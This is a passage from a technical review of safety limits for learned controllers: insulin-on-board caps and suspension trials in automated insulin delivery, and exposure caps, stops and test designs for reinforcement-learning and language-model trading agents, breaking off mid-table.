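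*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats automatic insulin dosing as a POMDP. The controller receives noisy glucose readings and a record of its own past doses, but no data on the patient's blood insulin level, meals or exercise. The patient's sensitivity to insulin also changes from day to day.

Exposure in this problem is the insulin still active in the body, because it determines how much further glucose can fall. The three limits then take these forms:

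- An exposure cap limits the active insulin, which engineers call insulin on board.
- A loss-triggered stop suspends delivery when glucose is low or about to become low.
- A forced reduction lowers the delivery rate as active insulin or the risk of low glucose grows.

### Counting insulin that is still active

A controller that keeps responding to high glucose before its earlier doses have taken effect will give too much insulin. Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues call this insulin stacking and give it as the reason for limits on active insulin (*Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, 2022). A cap on each dose doesn't prevent stacking, because a pump capped at 0.3 units every five minutes could still deliver 3.6 units in an hour.

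*Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* uses a cap that subtracts what is already active:

insulin needed = (glucose − target) / correction factor

largest dose = insulin needed − active insulin + basal dose

The correction factor is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin produces. If the active insulin already covers the need, the largest dose is the basal dose.

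Suppose a patient uses 36 units of insulin a day. The standard dosing rules that Huang and colleagues use as a benchmark then give a correction factor of 1800/36 = 50 mg/dL per unit. They also give a basal rate of 0.72 units an hour, or 0.06 every five minutes. The sensor reads 220 and the target is 120, so the patient needs 2 units on top of the basal dose. The pump gave an extra 3 units two hours ago. If insulin wears off evenly over five hours, 1.8 of those units are still active. The controller reacts to the high reading and requests 1.5 units, but the filter allows only

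2.0 − 1.8 + 0.06 = 0.26 units

The table shows where glucose would end up if the patient doesn't eat and the basal insulin alone would keep glucose steady:

| Dose now | Extra insulin active afterwards | Final glucose if one unit lowers it by 50 | Final glucose if one unit lowers it by 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units, as requested | 3.24 units | 58 | Below 40 |
| 0.26 units, after the cap | 2.00 units | 120 | 60 |
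| 0.06 units, basal only | 1.80 units | 130 | 76 |

The last column describes a patient who has become more sensitive to insulin, perhaps after exercise, while the filter still uses the old correction factor. The cap still prevents a disaster, but it allows a dose that lowers glucose to 60. With the right correction factor, the filter would have calculated a need of only 1.25 units and allowed nothing beyond the basal dose. This is why Villa-Tamayo and colleagues argue for a limit that adapts to the patient's current response.

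The filter estimates active insulin from the pump's delivery record and an assumption about how quickly insulin wears off. If the assumed duration is four hours instead of five, the estimate is 1.5 active units and the filter allows a dose of 0.56 units, more than twice the dose it allows at five hours. Assuming a longer duration lowers the risk of low glucose but leaves the patient with high glucose for longer.

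Meals make a fixed cap impractical. Under the same benchmark rules, this patient needs about 4.3 units for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, and a cap of 2 units would block more than half of that. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) therefore sets different limits for fasting and for the hours after a meal. If the patient doesn't announce meals, the filter has to detect them from rising glucose. If it detects a meal that didn't happen, it loosens the cap when there is no food to offset the extra insulin.

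### What suspension can and can't do

Suppose glucose reaches 70 while one extra unit of insulin is still active, enough to lower it by another 50. Suspending the basal insulin withholds 0.72 units an hour, so it takes 83 minutes to withhold a matching unit. The effect on glucose comes even later, because the withheld insulin would also have taken time to act.

The suspension also keeps raising glucose after it ends. The pump withholds 1.44 units in two hours, which eventually leaves glucose 22 mg/dL above its level when the suspension began. If the low reading was a sensor error and no extra insulin was active, the same suspension raises glucose by 72 mg/dL. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* raised this concern about false stops in 2011, although the studies it reviewed had found only mild rebounds.

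A pump can't suspend insulin delivery indefinitely either. A trader can hold cash for months, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. An early commercial pump with a suspension feature therefore stopped delivery for at most two hours.

*The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian position statement, advises against suspending the insulin pump to treat low blood sugar because this acts too slowly. Patients need fast-acting carbohydrates instead, and those who eat them while the pump stays suspended risk rebound high blood sugar. The statement also recommends changing the insulin settings if suspensions keep happening at the same time of day, which is evidence that the ordinary dosing is wrong.

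Stopping insulin earlier partly makes up for the delay. The same statement describes Basal-IQ, a commercial system that forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and suspends insulin delivery if the forecast is 80 mg/dL or lower, or if the current reading is 70 or lower. If glucose is at 110 and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, a straight-line forecast triggers the suspension 40 minutes before glucose would reach 70. But some falls would have levelled off without a suspension, so stopping earlier also makes an unnecessary stop more likely.

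A forced reduction can start even earlier, because it doesn't cut off all the insulin. *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* multiplies the controller's output by a factor between 0 and 1, based on the estimated active insulin and its limit. Halving this patient's basal rate would withhold 0.36 units an hour. That does less harm than a full cutoff if the warning is false, but takes twice as long to offset the same amount of active insulin.

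### Trials of automatic suspension

Researchers have tested insulin suspension in people much more thoroughly than trading researchers have tested stops on learning agents. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies, ten of them randomised trials, with 1,130 participants in total. Device makers funded five of the trials and gave other support to three more.

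*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) reports ASPIRE In-Home, one of the largest trials of automatic insulin suspension. All participants had frequent low glucose at night. One group used a pump that suspended insulin delivery when the sensor reading fell to a set level, usually 70 mg/dL. The other group used a pump and sensor without this feature.

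*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children* (Forlenza, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports the PROLOG trial of predictive suspension. Each participant spent three weeks with the feature and three weeks with an ordinary pump and sensor.

| | ASPIRE In-Home | PROLOG |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 247, aged 16 to 70 | 103, aged 6 to 72 |
| Comparison | Two groups for three months | Same people, three weeks each way |
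| Time below 70 mg/dL with suspension | 5.3% | 2.6% (median) |
| Time below 70 mg/dL without it | 8.1% | 3.2% (median) |
| Effect on high glucose | No meaningful change in long-term average | 32% of time above 180 with it, 33% without |

In both trials, the pumps followed preset basal rates and the patients requested their own meal doses. No reinforcement-learning agent chose the doses. The trials therefore show the effect of adding a stop to a conventional treatment plan, and a learned policy might respond to the stop differently.

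In ASPIRE In-Home, suspension reduced a combined measure of the depth and duration of night-time lows by 37.5 per cent. Four patients had a severe low, all in the group without suspension. This is weak evidence by itself, because chance would put all four in that group about 7 per cent of the time.

Long-term average glucose, measured from glycated haemoglobin in the blood, differed by only 0.05 percentage points between the groups. This average can hide short rebounds, though. The trial recorded 1,438 night-time suspensions that lasted the full two hours and had enough sensor data to analyse:

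| Time since suspension began | Average glucose | Below 70 | Above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, when delivery resumed | 93 mg/dL | 33.1% | 2.2% |
| 4 hours | 169 mg/dL | 3.9% | 26.0% |

A third of these suspensions ended with glucose still low, and two hours later a quarter of the patients' readings were above 200. Bergenstal and colleagues conclude that suspension didn't result in high glucose, which fits the average but not that quarter. Some of the rise may have come from food, since the trial didn't record whether patients ate. The full two-hour suspensions were only about a fifth of all nighttime suspensions, and probably included many of the more serious lows.

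The sensors that triggered the suspensions also measured the results, with an average error of 13.6 per cent. Medtronic, which makes the pump, sponsored the trial and took part in the analysis. But the reduction in lows was large, and PROLOG found a smaller one with another system and a less selected group of patients. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, a review of the wider evidence on Medtronic's feature, also found fewer lows, but slightly more high glucose.

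### Reinforcement-learning controllers

Recent evidence on learned dosing comes mostly from simulated patients. Huang and colleagues trained an agent that sees the past hour of glucose readings and insulin doses, then added a planner and a safety limiter. The planner uses a learned model to simulate 30 possible dose sequences over the next 30 minutes and discards any that lead to dangerously low glucose. The cut-off is 54 mg/dL in one part of the paper and 70 mg/dL in another. If every sequence looks unsafe, the limiter adjusts the agent's dose.

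They tested the system on ten simulated adults and ten simulated children. The benchmark was standard dosing by formula, which needs to know the carbohydrates in each meal. These are the shares of time in each range:

| | Standard dosing | Agent alone | Agent with planner and limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 70 to 180 | 69.9% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Adults, below 70 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Adults, above 180 | 32.7% | 28.6% | 23.9% |
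| Children, 70 to 180 | 66.5% | 53.2% | 55.2% |
| Children, below 70 | 8.0% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Children, above 180 | 25.2% | 43.3% | 41.6% |

For adults, the planner and limiter reduced high glucose but not low glucose, which is the main thing a safety limiter should prevent. The 2.5-point gain in time in range is doubtful. The three ranges cover every possible reading, so the adult figures should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 98 per cent with the planner and limiter and 103.5 per cent with standard dosing. Huang and colleagues didn't test the planner without the limiter, so nobody can tell which of them made the difference.

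Because of the delay, a dose can pass the planner's check and still cause a low later. The planner checks only the next 30 minutes, while the pregnancy statement reports that most lows come 1.5 to 4 hours after a meal dose. The agent's input also covers only the last hour, so in the worked example it leaves out the 3 units that the pump gave two hours ago. A cap on active insulin would count that dose, but the system has no such cap.

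Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, gave their agent even less information. It sees the past hour of glucose readings and no record of insulin. A separate safety module multiplies every dose by

(glucose / 112.5) × (glucose / previous reading)²

The module stops insulin delivery if glucose is below 80. It also forces a reduction based on the time of day, multiplying the dose by 0.8 in the evening and by 0.6 from midnight to 3 a.m.

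In ten-day tests on 30 simulated patients, glucose stayed in range for a median of 87 per cent of the time and below 70 mg/dL for 0.75 per cent. A conventional controller that knew about meals kept glucose in range 77 per cent of the time and below 70 for 2.9 per cent. These are good results, but Zhao and colleagues report no run without the safety module, so its contribution is unknown.

The module can also raise a dose instead of limiting it. If glucose is 220 and the previous reading was 215, the formula doubles the agent's dose, regardless of how much insulin is already active. In the worked example, the cap would have allowed almost nothing beyond the basal dose. Zhao and colleagues describe one simulated evening when the pump paused because earlier doses had been excessive, which looks like insulin stacking. They point out that the agent never gave more than 0.52 units at once, but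 0.52 units every three minutes is more than 10 units an hour.

Other systems check the dose itself. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a gate that forecasts glucose, estimates how uncertain the forecast is, and shrinks or rejects doses that could push glucose too low. In a simulator, the full system had over 60 per cent less risk of low glucose than other learned and model-based controllers. The comparison was between whole controllers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

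*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simulated test environment with a maximum bolus and a 60-minute wait between boluses. The wait slows insulin stacking but doesn't track how much insulin is still active. If insulin wears off steadily over five hours, a 3-unit dose still has 2.4 units active after an hour, and a second 3-unit dose raises the total to 5.4.

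A direct cap on active insulin can work alongside a learned policy. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* combines learned meal doses with a conventional controller and an outer safety layer. When the estimated active insulin gets too close to its limit, the layer raises the glucose target until the controller suspends delivery. This accounts for insulin already given, but it can't reverse a meal dose that turns out to be too large.

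These tests rely on simulators partly because training takes so long. Zhao and colleagues needed more than 4,000 simulated days for each patient, which would take over a decade with a real patient. But *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which learning-based control helped choose meal doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. Learning-based control is a broader category than reinforcement learning, however, and many people with type 2 diabetes still make some of their own insulin.

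## Testing a limit against the learned response

Researchers tested automatic insulin suspension by adding it to a treatment that otherwise stayed the same. A limit on a learning agent needs a more elaborate test because the agent can adapt to it during training. A binding limit also lowers the agent's average exposure, which reduces losses whether or not the limit acts at the right moments.

### Five versions of the agent

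A fair test runs five versions of the agent, called arms, on the same markets:

| Arm | Training | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Ordinary reward | Policy alone |
| Reward penalty | Reward minus a penalty for each breach | Policy alone |
| Limit at deployment only | Ordinary reward | Policy with filter |
| Limit in training and deployment | With the filter in place | Policy with filter |
| Constant smaller position | Ordinary reward, if the arm uses the policy at all | One fixed size, with the same average exposure as the limited agent |

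Comparing the first and third arms shows the effect of adding a filter to an already trained agent. The fourth arm shows what the agent gains by training with the filter, and the second shows whether a penalty could have had the same effect as the filter.

In the betting game, the last arm is a fixed stake. For a trading agent, it can be either a fixed holding in the market or the agent's positions all shrunk by the same factor. The fixed holding tests the timing of the agent and the limit together. Shrinking the positions keeps the agent's timing, so it tests the limit alone. The third and fourth arms will usually have different average exposures, so each needs its own version of the last arm, matched to its average.

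All arms of the test should see the same information. If only the agent that trained with the stop observes its drawdown, it may do better because of that information rather than the stop. Chistiakov and Yanovich (2026), in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning*, apply this rule to a related question, whether splitting an agent's feedback into parts helps it learn. In one study, an ordinary learner with the same information exactly reproduced the more elaborate method's results. In another, splitting the feedback made drawdown worse although the agent's objective stayed the same. They also fix the outcome measures in advance, so that a better intermediate score can't count as success if the final results get worse.

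### Less risk or better timing

In a test with only two arms, even a filter that blocks half of all bets at random would look like successful risk control. Added to an agent that always stakes 0.16, the filter cuts the standard deviation of the return per bet from 15.8 to 11.2 per cent of wealth. But, as with stops on independent returns, a smaller constant position does better. A constant stake of 0.08 has the same average exposure, a standard deviation of 7.9 per cent, and an expected log gain of 0.0096 per bet, compared with 0.0064 for the random filter.

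A limit that responds to losses is harder to judge. In an episode of two bets, a filter could halve the second stake if the first bet loses:

| Rule | Average stake | Expected log gain over both bets | Wealth after two losses, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stake 0.16 | 0.160 | 0.0257 | 70.6 |
| Halve the stake after a loss | 0.143 | 0.0249 | 77.3 |
| Always stake 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.0254 | 73.4 |

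Halving the stake after a loss grows wealth more slowly than keeping it constant, because one loss lowers the probability of winning only from 0.58 to 0.571, which doesn't justify so large a cut. But halving leaves more wealth after two losses, and an owner who cares mainly about drawdown could reasonably prefer it. The constant stake is therefore worth comparing with the reduced one on every measure, not just growth.

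*Interpretable Allocation and Model-Predictive Rebalancing of Equity Portfolios* (2026) describes a system that capped portfolio beta, which measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. The system lowered the cap when a market indicator rose, and it could also buy a few shares as a hedge. Exposure fell in all 70 combinations of settings, and median final wealth fell in 50 of them. The market grew at an annual rate of 0.27 on days with a tighter cap and 0.14 on other days, so the system held less of the market when it was rising faster. However, the cap was tighter on only 75 days. At an ordinary volatility of 16 per cent a year, the growth rate over 75 days has a standard error of about 0.29, so the bad timing may well be chance.

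*FinRL-X* (2026) reports the opposite result for a learned allocator. Adding a timing module raised returns and reduced drawdown between March 2018 and October 2025. Smaller holdings could explain the lower drawdown but are less likely to explain the higher return, because the market rose over the period. The result is therefore some evidence of good timing. Comparing the allocator with a constant position of the same average exposure would show how much the timing contributed.

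### What to measure

Five measures cover the main ways in which a limit can help or harm:

- Growth is the average log return per period, after trading costs.
- Tail loss is the expected shortfall, for example over the worst 1 per cent of episodes. With 500 episodes, that is an average of only five.
- Drawdown means the worst one in each run, and all runs need to be the same length.
- False stops are easy to count in a simulator, which records the state. In a market, the tester has to compare the stopped policy's paper returns with cash over a period fixed in advance.
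- Binding is how often the filter changes an action, and by how much.

A limit can trim fewer decisions and still be more restrictive. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, tested position caps of 20, 35 and 50 per cent in a simulated market. The 20 per cent cap trimmed an average of 128 decisions per run, compared with 143 for the 35 per cent cap, yet it reduced the agent's return from 42 to 24 per cent.

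A limit that seldom binds needs a long test, because the two arms behave identically when it doesn't bind. If the arms don't differ, the tester should check whether the filter ever changed anything before concluding that the limit is harmless.

### How many positions a test needs

Suppose 3.2 per cent of an agent's positions end in liquidation, which means that the exchange closes them because losses have used up the money backing them. A tester wants to detect whether a limit halves that rate to 1.6 per cent, with an 80 per cent chance of finding the effect if it exists. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, each arm needs

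n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent positions. With p₁ = 0.032 and p₂ = 0.016, this is

7.84 × (0.0310 + 0.0157) / 0.000256 ≈ 1,430

But positions opened on the same day are not independent, because one market move can liquidate many of them at once. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) found that intervals based on individual positions were about 2.5 times too narrow in a record of two fleets of trading agents. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so the test needs 2.5², or 6.25, times as many positions, which is about 9,000 in each arm.

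One of the fleets closed 6,400 positions in 47 days, or about 136 a day. At that rate, a test with two arms would take more than four months, and one with five arms would take about eleven months. Adding agents would hardly shorten either test. If each day's positions are equally correlated with one another, a factor of 6.25 at 136 positions a day implies a correlation of about 0.04. Doubling the number of positions per day would then add only about 8 per cent to the effective sample, whereas doubling the number of days would double it.

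The figure of 9,000 is rough because the factor of 2.5 may differ for liquidations. Running every arm every day also helps, because much of the shared market movement then cancels out when the arms are compared. Positions from the same agent are related too, so frequent trading doesn't fully make up for having few agents, and a fleet of about 100 split among five arms has only about 20 in each.

Testing a limit on many trades doesn't help if the test leaves out the crisis. In *Optimal Stop-Loss and Take-Profit Parameterization for Autonomous Trading Agent Swarm*, Li, Laryea and Ihlamur (2026) replayed more than 900 cryptocurrency trades under 8,960 combinations of exit settings. They first planned to choose the settings on older trades and test them on newer ones. The newer trades came from the opening phase of a war, and some test Sharpe ratios fell to about −5. They then shuffled the trades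 before dividing them, which spread the wartime trades across both groups.

Stops are partly meant for such periods, so the discarded test was more informative. In the shuffled data, the best simple settings used a 10 per cent stop instead of a 25 per cent one, and the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.42 to 0.52. Choosing the best of so many settings also inflates the result. If 8,960 independent settings were all equally good, the top one would still look almost four standard errors better than the average by chance. These settings overlap heavily, so the effect is smaller here, but the researchers did not correct for it and describe their results as in-sample.

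### Two fleets of language-model agents

Barton and colleagues work at the research group that built and ran both fleets. In the first, 3,505 agents traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens with their users' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second traded perpetual futures (leveraged contracts with no expiry date) from June to August 2026. Most of its agents started with $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. Language models made the decisions in both fleets, following their users' strategies and settings.

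The second fleet gives the clearest evidence on exposure. Barton and colleagues divided its 6,400 closed positions into six equal bands by the market's volatility in the 24 hours before entry:

| Volatility band | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Liquidation rate | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
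| 4 | 0.94% | 5 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 6 (wildest) | 1.75% | 5 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

At a leverage of 5, a price move of about 20 per cent against the agent uses up the money backing its position. If hourly moves are independent, a move of that size is about 13 times the typical daily move in the calmest band but only 2.3 times the typical daily move in the wildest. The median position was also larger in the wildest band, at $5,000 compared with $3,500 in the calmest.

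However, the liquidation rate reaches 4.6 per cent in the third band and then stays near 4 per cent, so volatility explains only part of the risk. Another part came from the users' settings. Agents with a momentum strategy and the highest trading frequency held about 11 per cent of the positions but accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations. Roughly 18 per cent of their positions were liquidated, compared with a little over 1 per cent of all the others.

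When a user named a leverage figure in the strategy text, the agent's leverage followed it closely. Leverage may therefore have stayed at 5 because nobody asked the agents to adjust it for volatility, rather than because they couldn't.

#### Reminders in the prompt

The developers tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to work out how far the price was from liquidation before opening a position. Agents stated the distance in 45 per cent of cases and chose the same position sizes anyway. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the others. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents stated the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade, so stating it probably didn't cause the extra liquidations.

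The first fleet, described in Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, had limits of both kinds. A trade-size setting in the prompt guided the model, and separate code enforced a maximum trade size of between 5 and 100 per cent. In tests before launch, numbers in the prompt proved unreliable. When the developers gave agents minimum percentages for how often to hold back from trading, agents on the highest activity setting traded less than those on the middle one. Replacing the numbers with comparative wording fixed the problem. Every agent in the live event had the hard cap, so the record doesn't show what would have happened without it.

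#### The stop-and-target order

The record's most direct evidence on stops concerns an order that closes a position automatically after a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain. Compared with the agents' own exits, the order improved the average result by 39 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) per position, with an interval from 21 to 57. About 60 per cent of the improvement came from the 205 liquidated positions, whose results improved by an average of 717 basis points, compared with 16.6 for the other 6,195 positions.

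Barton and colleagues never say outright whether this comparison was live, but the numbers point to a reconstruction from recorded prices. The weighted average of the two gains is

(205 × 717 + 6,195 × 16.6) / 6,400 ≈ 39.0

so the result covers every closed position in the record. The agents had already closed these positions in their own way, or lost them to liquidation, and a position can close only once. The researchers also compared 16 exit rules on these data, which would be very hard to do live. Agents did use stop-and-target orders on some live positions, but the record mentions only 131 such exits.

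A reconstruction compares both exits using the same prices, which removes a lot of noise. But it can't show what the agent would have done with the money after an earlier exit. If the agent had reopened the same position at once, the stop would have saved much less.

The order also combines a stop with a profit target, so the 39 basis points are the effect of both together. The target matters in this fleet because 43 per cent of positions were up at least 3 per cent at some point in their first 24 hours, and about half of those still closed at a loss.

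None of the 16 exit rules was profitable, because the entries had no edge. Eleven were clearly better than the agents' own exits, but the best still lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position, with an interval from −25 to +8.

For a fleet that loses money, any rule that closes positions early may help just by reducing the time at risk. The matching control would close every position after a fixed time, chosen to give the same average holding period as the rule. Positions held for more than a day did better than those held for less than an hour, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the agents chose how long to hold each position, so this is not a fair comparison either.

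Widening the stops in the most volatile quarter of positions made results worse by 69 basis points, even though a 2 per cent stop is well within an ordinary day's movement in a volatile market. The natural next test is to widen the stop and lower the leverage together, so that the loss when the stop is hit stays the same. Barton and colleagues recommend scaling leverage to volatility in the order system, but they report no test of it.

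#### What a risk screen would have blocked

The record also allows a rough estimate of false alarms. Barton and colleagues trained a small model to flag the riskiest 10 per cent of orders after the agents had written them. It flagged about 640 orders and caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a model that used 25 ordinary measurements. Blocking every order it flagged would have stopped roughly eight harmless orders for every liquidation prevented.

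Blocking the momentum agents with the highest trading frequency would have affected a similar share of positions and prevented 128 liquidations. This comparison makes the simple rule look better than it is, because the researchers identified the risky group from the same liquidations. It is still a good reason to test a rule based on the users' settings before building a more complicated screen.

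#### How far to trust the record

The simulated accounts incurred no slippage, the difference between the expected price and the price obtained. Stops often trigger in fast markets, where slippage is worst. On positions that were not liquidated, an extra cost of 17 basis points per exit would eliminate the improvement from the stop-and-target order.

Another flaw, by contrast, may have understated how much a stop would save. The simulator liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have, so real agents would have been liquidated earlier and more often. The simulator also left out funding payments, which holders of these contracts regularly make to each other. A small real-money group made trades of $14 to $2,000, but the researchers analysed it together with the rest.

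The operator wrote the study, which is a reason for caution, especially since outsiders can't examine the raw data. But the researchers report results that a company wouldn't invent to sell a product. Their fleet lost money and did worse than ordinary traders on the same exchange, and they retracted three of their own earlier findings.

These agents also differ from the ones a five-arm test is about. They ran on general language models with no training on this task, so a liquidation had never lowered their reward. The record shows that prompting didn't make them adjust leverage to volatility, but not that a policy trained with losses in its reward would also fail to do so.

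*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* covers four more prompted agents, all built by its authors. All four followed their risk rules closely, including the one that lost money, so obeying a limit isn't enough to make an agent profitable. Only 18 per cent of the 2,627 positions involved real orders, and there was no comparison group without stops.

### A learned policy blended with a rule

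Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, trained an agent to divide money between cash and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm. A fixed rule classifies the market from recent price trends and the VIX and suggests a position. The system then holds 40 per cent of what the agent proposes plus 60 per cent of what the rule suggests, both in training and in the final test. These are some of the results, as shares of wealth:

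| Market | Rule's position | Held if the agent proposes 1 | Held if the agent proposes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising and calm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Rising and stressed | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Falling and calm | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Falling in a crisis | −0.8 | −0.08 | −0.48 |

The blend sets a hard ceiling for each type of market, because the agent can't propose more than 1. But it also changes proposals that are already below the ceiling, and it can increase exposure, which an exposure limit would never do. In a calm rising market, for example, an agent that proposes holding only cash ends up with 60 per cent in shares.

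The agents trained on data from 2010 to 2017. Duong and Huynh chose the 60 per cent weight on data from 2018 and 2019, and ran the final test from 2020 to 2022:

| Method | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Worst drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold SPY throughout | 17.6% | 0.34 | 34.1% |
| PPO with profit as the reward | 17.6% | 0.34 | 34.1% |
| PPO with a drawdown penalty | 5.9% | 0.33 | 9.5% |
| Volatility scaling, no learning | 8.0% | 0.23 | 28.9% |
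| Portfolio insurance, no learning | −2.8% | 0.00 | 21.7% |
| PPO-HRAP | 27.6% | 0.64 | 18.5% |

No arm held a constant smaller position, but the figures for holding SPY give a good estimate of how one would have performed. Mixing SPY with cash in fixed proportions barely changes the Sharpe ratio, so it would have stayed near 0.34. A constant 27 per cent in SPY would have returned about 6 per cent with a drawdown of about 10 per cent. The agent with the drawdown penalty did almost exactly the same, so it seems to have learned to hold a smaller position but not when to reduce it. Volatility scaling and portfolio insurance did worse than a constant position would have.

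PPO-HRAP did better, returning 27.6 per cent. A constant holding between zero and 100 per cent of wealth would have returned at most about 17.6 per cent, so smaller positions can't explain the result. Its average exposure was 0.88 when the VIX was low and 0.43 when the VIX was high. The timing was good in this period, but the period included only one crash and one long decline to judge it by.

The fixed rule may account for most of the benefit. The agent trained for profit held SPY all the time, so adding the blend at deployment would have produced a position of 0.4 plus 0.6 times the rule's position. Anyone with the price data can calculate the result without training an agent. Duong and Huynh don't report that result or the result of following the rule alone, so readers can't tell from the paper what the learning added.

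The main results come from one training run, with random seed 42. The five-seed averages include that seed, but some of the figures are inconsistent with the single run. With another learning algorithm and profit as the reward, the worst drawdown was 34.1 per cent in the single run but averaged only 4.7 per cent over the five. One drawdown of 34.1 per cent would bring the average to at least 6.8. The drawdowns of the agent with the penalty are also inconsistent. At least some of the baselines in one of the two sets of results must be wrong or come from a different set-up, which also weakens the conclusion about the penalty.

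PPO-HRAP's results are consistent across the five seeds, with an average return of 27.3 per cent. It traded heavily, replacing the equivalent of its whole portfolio about 51 times in three years. At the assumed cost of 0.1 per cent per trade, trading took about 5 per cent of wealth, and doubling the cost would take roughly another 5 per cent.

### Smaller tests and the missing arms

*FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026) describes an agent that trades NASDAQ shares using warnings that a language model extracts from news. The Risk-First design filters out unreliable warnings, penalises dangerous exposure in the reward, and forces the agent to sell when a circuit breaker triggers. Together, the three changes reduced the worst drawdown from 58.4 to 56.1 per cent and raised returns. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

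This is a very small reduction for a system with a forced-sale rule. Making every position 4 per cent smaller would have reduced the drawdown by about as much. The higher return suggests that something else improved too, but the reported comparison doesn't separate the effect of the circuit breaker from the effects of the penalty and the news filter.

*A Risk Management Agent with Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Trading* uses a learned limit. One system decides what to trade, and a second, trained separately, sets the exposure, position sizes and stop levels. The trading system can't change these limits, so they are external to it. But the second system is also a learned policy that depends on risk estimates, and it can be wrong in the same ways as the first. The researchers removed its components one at a time and found that estimates of extreme losses mattered most, while market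 regime labels mattered less. This experiment shows which inputs the risk system needs, but not whether it does better than a fixed cap with the same average exposure.

Xue's test of position caps is simpler and easier to interpret. The same rule-based agent traded with and without a cap in 120 simulated markets. The cap lowered total return by an average of 4.5 percentage points and the worst drawdown by 1.5 points. It reduced drawdown in 80 per cent of the markets and raised the return in only 23 per cent.

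In a smaller set of simulations, tightening the cap to 20 per cent also lowered the Sharpe ratio, from 7.9 without a cap to 7.1. A proportionally smaller version of the uncapped agent would have kept a ratio near 7.9, so it would probably have earned more at the same volatility. The tightest setting may also have restricted how much the agent could trade, which makes the effect of the cap itself less certain.

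In tests on real prices for the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ethereum, the cap's effect depended on the period. Over the full five years to May 2026, the agent with the cap returned 13.6 per cent and the one without it returned 7.5 per cent. When Xue split the data into four overlapping two-year periods, the agent without the cap earned more in three of them. The cap reduced drawdown in the first two periods and increased it in the last two.

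These are the arms that each study reports:

| Study | No limit | Reward penalty | Limit at deployment only | Limit in training and deployment | Same average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barton and colleagues, exit orders | Yes | No | Yes, reconstructed | No | No |
| Duong and Huynh | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as a blend | No |
| Risk-First agent | Yes | Only in the bundle | No | Only in the bundle | No |
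| Learned risk-management agent | Unclear | No | Yes, trained separately | No | No |
| Xue, position caps | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Neither Barton and colleagues nor Xue could have included the two arms that require training, because their agents don't learn from rewards. Earlier studies have other gaps. The comparison of learning and non-learning policies gave both the same drawdown limit, and the study of investment mandates tested penalties but no live filter on its agents. The agents that traded with hidden regimes had no added limit.

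## Keeping limits working in live systems

A limit that did well in every test still gives no protection against orders that bypass it. Live systems also fail in ways that simulators usually leave out, such as a frozen price feed or a crash in the software that enforces the limit.

### One order's path to the market

Suppose an agent may hold at most $20,000 of one company's shares. It holds $5,000 and proposes to buy another $10,000, which the filter approves. A program called an order router then splits the order into ten $1,000 orders and sends them to a broker, which forwards them to an exchange. Reports of completed trades, called fills, travel back the same way.

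A check can't catch an error that arises after it. If the router has a fault and sends 100 small orders instead of ten, the filter's approval of the original $10,000 is no protection. Each point on the path therefore needs its own limit:

| Point on the path | Limit that acts there | Data it needs | If the data are old or the limit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Position, group and leverage caps, and forced reductions | Wealth and its peak, positions, open orders, prices | Block orders that add exposure |
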